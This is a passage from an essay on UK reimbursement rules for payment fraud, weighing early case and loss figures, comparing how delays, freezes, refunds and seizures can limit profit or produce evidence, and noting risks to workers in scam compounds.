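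Reimbursement leaves the fraudster with the money and shifts the loss to the banks. It reduces fraud only if it leads banks to block more payments and close more mule accounts. Early results are mixed. In the first half of 2025, the trade body UK Finance counted 8 percent fewer cases of this kind of fraud than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12 percent. Cases were also falling before the rules began. The rules do not cover payments abroad, so fraudsters may direct more victims to foreign accounts. Critics had worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, but the fall in cases gives no sign of that so far.

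Each of these measures can replace punishment or help to bring it about, depending on what happens to the information.

| Measure | When it only limits the profit | When it also produces evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment delay | The customer cancels and nobody reports the attempt | The bank tells the police which account would have received the money |
| Freeze | The account belongs to a mule who knows nothing | The police identify whoever tries to withdraw or move the money |
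| Reimbursement | The bank pays the claim and closes the file | The bank links claims and passes them to the police |
| Asset seizure | The owner abandons the assets and stays abroad | The owner goes to court and has to explain where they came from |

The British rules encourage reporting, because victims have to contact their bank to get a refund, and the bank can require them to report the fraud to the police or let the bank do so. The receiving bank also has a financial reason to find out who controls the account. But protecting victims' money can conflict with identifying offenders. Freezing the account quickly saves the victim's money but warns the offender. Watching it for a week may reveal his associates, but other victims may lose their savings in the meantime.

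Lower profits may also hurt the workers in the compounds before they hurt the owners. If banks block more payments, managers may beat more workers for missing their targets, so governments that cut off the money also need to help them get out.
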